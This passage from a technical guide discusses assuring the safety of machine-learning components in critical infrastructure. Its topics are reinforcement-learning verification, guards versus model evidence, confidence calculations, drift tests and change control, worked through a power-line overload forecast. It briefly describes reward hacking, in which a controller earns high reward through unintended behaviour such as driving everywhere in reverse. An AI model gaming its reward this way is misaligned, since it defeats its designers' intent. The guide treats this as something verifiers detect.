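AMLAS was written for models that learn from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a controller produces its own data by acting, usually in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets of stage 3 with separate plans for training, the developers' own tests and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see while they work. The simulator has to meet the four data standards.

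Because safety now depends on a sequence of actions, the error log must record sequences too. Verifiers should also look for *reward hacking*, in which a controller earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. One of the paper's examples is a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 percent of missions.

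| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. This is a good argument for keeping the verification plan secret, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 250 trials, the drop to 57.6 percent could easily be due to chance. The developers' 60.2 percent is also uncertain, since the true rate could well be 58 or 59 percent. An average of 15.9 steps does not show that every mission takes fewer than 20.

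The verifiers also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The reported results make sense, so this is probably only a slip in the paper. But an assessor should compare every such formula with the requirement in words, because a proof of the wrong property can look just as convincing as a proof of the right one.

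### Trust in guards or in models

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that evidence of this kind can ever justify much confidence. Tests alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Engineers of conventional critical software also rely on understanding the design well enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults, but nobody understands a trained network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the network as little as possible and rely on simpler guards, arranged in layers, for safety.

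Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. Conventional navigation software can check the drone's position and override the learned controller, whatever that controller does. Nuclear power stations use similar layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system, on which the main safety claim rests, acts if the plant still leaves that range.

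The argument for seeking evidence about the model itself is that a guard may be unable to measure the hazard independently. A guard that keeps a car from hitting pedestrians has to find them, which conventional software cannot do well. If the guard instead uses the car's own learned picture of the road, it will also miss any pedestrian missing from that picture. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car first detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never worked out her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had no path to check. Railways face this problem when a camera has to spot people on the track.

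Bloomfield and Rushby accept that perception has no simple guard and that both approaches are needed. They suggest adding a second learned system, with different sensors or software, to reduce how often a crude conventional backup has to act. The strong safety claim would apply only to the backup. Designers can also change the task so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception, for example by running a driverless shuttle on an isolated track.

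The backup still does not cover some hazards. American tests of automatic emergency brakes found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against side-on collisions at junctions. At junctions, the learned model is the last defence regardless of what is written in the safety case, so someone has to assess it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that careful training and testing are good practice but do not establish a limit on how often the model fails. If they are right, nobody can yet give strong assurance for some of these functions, and a company should not claim that it can.

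The line is an easier case because the relay measures the load through its own transformer and the guard takes its data from a conventional state estimate. If the company switched to a learned state estimator, the guard would lose much of its value as evidence, because a flawed estimate could make it err in ways nobody can predict.

Guards are still not enough here, because they cannot make up for a missed overload and the relay alone does not meet the target. The company therefore needs evidence about the forecast, which it can get because a 5 percent miss rate is an undemanding target. Bloomfield and Rushby call even a failure rate of 10⁻³ weak assurance. Their objection to trusting models is strongest near 10⁻⁹, where no feasible test could show whether a model is that reliable.

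### Missing requirements and causal models

Guards and tests help little if the requirement is wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that its systems met their safety requirements; the mistakes were in the requirements themselves. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

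This gap between what people need and what they specify is wider for learned models, because engineers often use them where the environment is too complicated to describe in full. A *causal model* of the environment, which states what causes what and how strongly, could narrow the gap. Engineers can use it to derive requirements, trace hazards, check probabilistic guarantees and decide what to monitor in operation.

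Suppose an outage on a neighbouring line adds 40 MW to the line's load at any given level of demand, but crews take neighbouring lines out of service mainly in mild weather. The records then show an average load of 430 MW during outages and 440 MW otherwise, and a network could learn that outages are harmless. If a neighbouring line trips on a cold evening when this one would have carried 475 MW, the load reaches 515 MW.

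A causal model separates the effect of mild weather, which lowers demand and also prompts maintenance, from the effect of the outage itself, which raises the load. The engineers can then require the forecast to rise by about 40 MW when a neighbouring line trips, and test this by changing only that line's status in the input.

The approach is still a research proposal, and it depends on knowing the causes. Grid engineers can calculate the 40 MW from the laws of electricity, but nobody has comparable equations for how pedestrians behave near a level crossing. Any cause the engineers leave out of the model will also be missing from the requirements.

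### Numbers for doubt

A safety case supports separate judgements of how reliable the system is and how confident anyone can be of that. For example, it might support 95 percent confidence that the forecast is reliable enough to miss fewer than 5 percent of overloads.

The first top claim for the line needs all seven claims in its table to hold. If cᵢ is the assessor's confidence in each one, then

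confidence in the top claim ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − cᵢ).

This *sum of doubts* is valid however the doubts are related. If they are independent, the assessor can multiply the seven confidences instead. If each confidence is 95 percent, summing the doubts gives an overall confidence of 65 percent, and multiplying the confidences gives about 70 percent.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how confident one would need to be in each part of a seven-part argument about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks to have 95 percent confidence overall. Each part needed about 99.3 percent, which they expect to be extremely hard to reach. Testing the line forecast to 99.3 percent confidence would require 97 overloads without a miss instead of 59, and reaching 97 would take nearly two and a half years.

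Both formulas give a more thorough argument a lower score, because every extra claim that carries any doubt reduces the total. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both formulas, no longer recommend them for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). Their newer method considers why an argument has several parts. Different kinds of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence. If a code review and a test of the guard each leave a 10 percent doubt, together they leave 1 percent if the doubts are independent, and at most 10 percent if the same flaw could escape both.

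A more basic objection is that these numbers are opinions that look like measurements. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather. But words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. Barrett and colleagues propose a structured procedure in which language models stand in for the experts, so that others can reproduce the estimates. These estimates can still be wrong, though, and different language models often make the same mistakes.

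Numbers are more useful for finding out what happens if a claim is false. Suppose the assessor has a 5 percent doubt about the automatic function, and in the worst case it is useless. The relay alone would let through 0.4 overloads a year, so the expected figure is

0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.058 a year,

or one in about 17 years. Without a relay, the same 5 percent doubt would add two uncorrected overloads a year to the expected figure. An assessor can reasonably use such sums to compare designs or find the claim that most needs work. A pass mark of 95 percent would mostly encourage people to write down higher numbers.

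### An assessor's questions

The questions below run from the meaning of the claim to the conditions for withdrawing approval.

| Question | Answer that should lead to rejection |
|---|---|
| 1. What does the top claim promise? | "The model is 98 percent accurate." |
| 2. Who looked for hazards? | Only the team that built the model |
| 3. Where does the operating envelope end? | "Normal conditions" |
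| 4. Do the main terms keep their meaning throughout? | The claim counts overloads that would have happened without a shift, but the tests count recorded ones |
| 5. Who chose the test data? | The developer |
| 6. What does the guard use to see the plant? | The model's own sensor |
| 7. Why would the backup work when the model fails? | "A different company made it." |
| 8. Which cases does the failure rate cover? | Only those in which the model gave an answer |
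| 9. Which doubts remain, and who accepted them? | "None." |
| 10. What would end the approval? | "Nothing, as long as the hardware stays the same." |

The order saves work because a vague top claim makes the later answers impossible to judge. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise investigating defeaters by starting with doubts that are likely to prove correct, easy to check, or likely to force a major redesign.

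They also want outsiders to do some of the reviewing. An external review of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. One person involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' mindset, because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. A developer who has that wish can bias the choice of test data without being dishonest, for example by dropping a stormy week because the records look untidy.

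The last question matters most for models that a supplier runs. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update such a model without the owner's control, so the owner may no longer be using the version that the assessor approved.

Some problems that lead to rejection are easy to fix. If the guard depends on the model's own sensor, the company may only need to install another meter and repeat the guard's tests. But if the developer chose the test data, the company has to run the 18-month trial again unless an independent team can recover the complete records.

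## Keep the evidence valid in operation

The assessor's approval of the line function would rest on tests of one version of the network, with particular meters and a particular grid layout. All of these will change, and so will the load as people buy heat pumps and electric cars. The company therefore has to watch for signs that its evidence no longer applies, and decide in advance when to take control away from the function.

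### Authority in stages

CISA advises operators to test AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic copies that include real hardware, before connecting it to the live plant. The line function can then gain authority in stages.

| Stage | What the function may do | Move up when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Compute orders without sending them | It has caught 59 overloads without a miss | (A miss restarts the count) |
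| Limited authority | Order shifts of up to 20 MW, with operators adding the rest | 299 orders in a row have taken effect in time, and the record covers 42 evenings with overloads | A shift overloads another line |
| Full authority | Order any admissible shift inside the operating envelope | | The drift test reaches its limit, or the forecast misses five overloads within a year |

The middle stage produces evidence that shadow mode cannot, because power stations receive real orders and operators experience needless shifts. With its 35 MW margin, the function orders about 700 shifts a year, so it will reach 299 in about five months. If none of those orders is late, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one order in 100 is late. The trial should include a cold spell, since the earlier trial shifts took place in mild weather.

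Evidence for the evenings takes longer to gather because the shadow trial covered only 18 of them. Two more years at 12 evenings a year, with operators standing by throughout, would bring the record to 42. If the forecast still had no misses, its miss rate per evening would be below about 7 percent.

In North America, an outside review may also be necessary. *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a mandatory standard for the high-voltage grid from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), applies to automatic schemes that correct grid problems such as overloads. The line function would probably count as one. Before such a scheme enters service, its owner must submit the design to the regional reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it. The owner must then resolve any reliability problems the coordinator finds.

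### A running test for drift

A month has about 1,460 half-hours, so 99 percent intervals should miss about 15 times. If misses were independent, 30 or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 4,000, so 30 misses would suggest that the miss rate had doubled to about 2 percent.

Engineers will not wait for the end of the month, however, and frequent checks with a test designed for a single look produce too many false alarms. As *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes, guarantees for a fixed sample size do not extend to continuous monitoring. A *sequential test* allows engineers to look after every half-hour. They start each month with M = 1 and update it by

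M ← M × q/p after a miss,

M ← M × (1 − q)/(1 − p) otherwise,

where p is the promised miss rate, 0.01, and q is a rate worth detecting, here 0.02. Each miss doubles M, and each covered half-hour reduces it by about 1 percent. If the intervals keep their promise, M does not grow on average, because 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often the engineers look. An alarm at 100 would therefore be false in at most one month in 100, or about once in eight years.

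A month with 30 misses gives

2³⁰ × (0.98/0.99)¹⁴³⁰ ≈ 530,

and if the misses were evenly spread, M would pass 100 in the fourth week. A month with 15 misses leaves M at about 0.014. Without the monthly restart, a good month would therefore hide a bad one that followed it, since 0.014 × 530 is only about 7. Statisticians call products of this kind martingales, and *WATCH* (2025) uses a more elaborate version to monitor deployed AI.

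The guarantee holds only if the chance of a miss is at most 1 percent in every half-hour, whatever happened just before. Storms break this condition. Eight misses in a row on the first night of the month would raise M to 256 and set off the alarm, even if the intervals still missed only 1 percent of the time over the year. If misses normally come in bursts of five, a month should contain about three bursts. Thirty misses would then be six bursts, which would happen by chance in about one month in 13, so they are weak evidence of drift.

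*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that a monitor's scores can inherit this dependence from the forecast's errors. One remedy is to score each day once, by whether it contained any miss, but this makes the test much slower. If one day in ten normally contains a miss, detecting a doubling of that rate would typically take more than three months.

Engineers should also look at when the misses occurred. If 18 of the 30 occurred during one nine-hour storm, the other 12 are about as many as expected for the rest of the month, so the storm margin needs attention first. If the misses are spread over 25 days, a general change in demand is more likely.

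### Overloads that never happened

The test compares each interval with the load that would have arrived without a shift. In most half-hours, the meter records that load 30 minutes later. In the 700 half-hours when the function acts, its shift changes the load that the meter records. Excluding these half-hours would discard only 4 percent of the record but nearly all of the overloads.

The engineers can add back the shift's estimated effect, as they did for the operators' shifts in the shadow trial, but the result is a range. If that range includes 500 MW, nobody can say whether an overload would have occurred without the shift.

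Recording such cases as uncertain is better than forcing a decision. Suppose a year has 36 definite overloads, two of which the forecast missed, and eight uncertain ones on which the function acted. The miss rate is 2/36, or 5.6 percent, if none of the eight was real, and 2/44, or 4.5 percent, if all were. The forecast's budget of 5 percent lies between the two.

Other true outcomes are known only after a delay. If the company corrects its meter data once a month, engineers should run the test on the raw readings and repeat it on the corrected ones. *The Premise Is the Problem* also cites monitors that need only a few true outcomes, or that use a second model to estimate the errors. For the line, the second model would be trained mostly on half-hours in which the function did not act, so its estimates would be least reliable for overloads.

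### Return to conventional control

CISA gives no numbers for the thresholds at which a plant should revert to non-AI systems, so the company has to derive them from its own budget. The function should hand over at once if the state estimate is more than two minutes old or the guard stops working. Drift develops more slowly, so when M exceeds 100, the function can return to limited authority while engineers investigate.

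The limit of five missed overloads is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting faults quickly. False alarms would be rare, because a forecast that exactly meets its 5 percent budget would miss five or more of 40 overloads only about once in 20 years. But a forecast that had deteriorated to a 20 percent miss rate would typically take seven or eight months to reach the limit. The company can tolerate that delay only because the relay stops 99 of 100 missed overloads. Restoring full authority should require an explanation of the fault and a test of the repair, because a quiet week in April is weak evidence that an error that appears on very cold evenings has been fixed.

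Reverting is useful only if the fallback works, and time is the first constraint. If the function hands over to operators at 17:45 and an overload is due at 18:00, they have three minutes to understand the situation and act, because the stations take 12 minutes to respond. If they act later, only the relay can protect the line.

The operators also need practice. CISA warns that they may lose their manual skills, though it offers no measurements to support this. Past failures show that takeover can also go badly for other reasons. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had failed, so they had no reason to take over. When the British flight-planning system failed in 2023, staff took over but worked at less than a tenth of the usual rate. A company should therefore test how operators learn of a failure and how much work they can handle, as well as whether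 they remember the procedure.

Suppose five teams share the control room. Before the function was introduced, each handled about eight overloads a year. If the function has full authority, it leaves only four missed overloads a year even if it uses its whole budget, which is less than one per team. The company could have operators handle one overload in five by hand, giving each team one or two a year. If they missed one in ten of these, the probability of a missed overload would rise by 0.02, within the 0.03 that the budget allows for periods of suspension. Teams could get the rest of their practice from simulated replays of old overloads, which could also be used to measure how often each team succeeds. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, including their own senses.

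The equipment needs regular tests too. NERC requires a functional test of most remedial action schemes at least once every six years. If a switch used only by the fallback breaks unnoticed once in 50 years on average, it would be broken about 6 percent of the time with tests every six years and 1 percent with yearly tests. The emergency plan may also depend on spare capacity at a hydroelectric station, and operators should confirm that capacity every day in winter.

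### Changes that invalidate evidence

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, continuously improving a model undermines its verification, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The text recommends assessing update procedures from the earliest design stages. For the line, the company can list in advance what each change would affect.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that usually survives |
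|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Forecast miss rate, interval margin, proofs about the network | Guard, station response, relay |
| Vendor update | Everything the software touches, until the vendor shows what changed | Relay, if it is separate |
| New sensor | Limits in the state checks, analysis of shared causes, and the forecast if it uses the sensor | Station response |
| New line nearby | Forecast, margins, guard's flow calculations, operational profile | Accuracy of the existing meters |

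A new line can make the system miss its safety target even if every component works as well as before. If the new line sends extra power over the old one and doubles the overloads to 80 a year, uncorrected overloads also double at the same probability of failure, from one every 25 years to one every 12 or 13.

Frequent retraining is a particular problem because a model replaced every three months meets only about ten overloads. Even if it misses none of them, the company can conclude only that its miss rate is below 26 percent. The company should therefore retrain rarely, and only for a stated reason.

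Engineers can save some retesting by running the old and new versions on the same cases. The new version's miss rate cannot exceed the old version's plus the share of overloads that only the new version misses. If 299 simulated overloads include none that only the new version misses, that share is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. An upper limit of 4 percent on the old version's miss rate then gives a limit of 5 percent for the new version, which still meets the budget, but an old limit of 5 percent gives 6 percent, which does not. The chance that the new limit is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that the old limit and the 1 percent limit are wrong. The comparison is valid only if the simulated overloads resemble real ones and the developers did not use them for training.

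The new version should then run in shadow mode while the old one keeps control. The company should keep the old version installed after the change, to be able to switch back within minutes.

### Would CIP-010 register a model update?

North American utilities already have change-control rules in CIP-010, NERC's standard for configuration changes to important grid computers. Version 4, which is still in general use, requires a *baseline configuration*, a record of each system's operating software, commercial or open-source applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches. A change to any of these triggers the change-control process.

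A model update that arrives as a new release of an installed application would therefore change the baseline. If the supplier replaces only the file of network weights, it is less clear whether the baseline changes, because the list does not mention models. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020) explains that intentionally installed software could count as custom if it is neither commercial nor open-source. A utility could put the weights in that category, but the explanation does not clearly require it to. If the model runs on the supplier's own servers, an update may not change the utility's baseline at all. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* gives the same warning about vendor updates. Ampyx is a consultancy with services to sell, but the standard's wording supports the warning.

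Version 5 of NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* is less likely to catch a change in the model's behaviour, because it no longer requires a baseline. It requires utilities to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of cyber security controls, such as password rules or network access. New weights that make the forecast 30 MW too low don't alter those controls. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved version 5 in March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2028, though utilities may adopt it earlier, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026).

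The closest parallel to updating a model's weights is in NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), which leaves routine updates to anti-virus signatures out of scope because they do not change how the control works. A supplier could argue that new weights are out of scope for the same reason. Software updates are among the examples of changes that may need authorisation, and utilities must check the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so. But the tests that version 5 requires before a change cover security controls, not forecasts. A record of full compliance with CIP-010 therefore cannot show that the model still behaves as it did when the assessor approved it.

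The rules for remedial action schemes require a new review when a scheme's logic changes, but they exempt "correcting existing errors", and a supplier could describe almost any retraining that way. The review also only has to cover the proposed modification, although retraining a model to improve holiday forecasts can change its forecasts for every other day. The company should set its own stricter rule. It can record a checksum of the model's weights (a short code that changes whenever the file does) and block any version whose checksum nobody has approved. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the company needs a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes.

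### Records of every half-hour

CISA advises operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with their times, under an identity distinct from those of human users and ordinary machines. For the line, each half-hour's record should contain:

- the network's version and checksum
- every input exactly as the network received it, with the meter's own time stamp
- the state estimate, including which lines it treated as in service
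- the forecast, the interval and the threshold for acting
- the guard's decision, the order sent and the stations' measured response
- any suspension or change of settings, with the person responsible and the reason
- the load that followed and, after a shift, the range it could have reached without one

Investigators need the original inputs because corrected data can hide a failure. Suppose a frozen meter reported 455 MW when the line carried 490 MW, and someone later corrected the archive. A replay with 490 MW might produce an alarm, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the function had worked.

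The log must also include the half-hours in which nothing seemed to happen, because any missed overloads will be among them. Overloads that occur while the function is suspended also count as demands. Otherwise the company could improve its apparent failure rate by switching the function off on difficult evenings.

NERC requires the owner of a remedial action scheme to analyse each operation, and each failure to operate when expected, normally within 120 days. The analysis must establish whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had unwanted effects. At 700 shifts a year, the owner would have about two analyses to do each day, so software would have to do most of them from the log and leave the doubtful ones to engineers.

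Utilities need to keep evidence of compliance with version 5 of CIP-010 for only three years, which is too short for rare conditions. The line has four overloads a year during outages, so three years of records would contain 12. The company should keep its records for as long as the function is in service, together with every version of the network that produced them.
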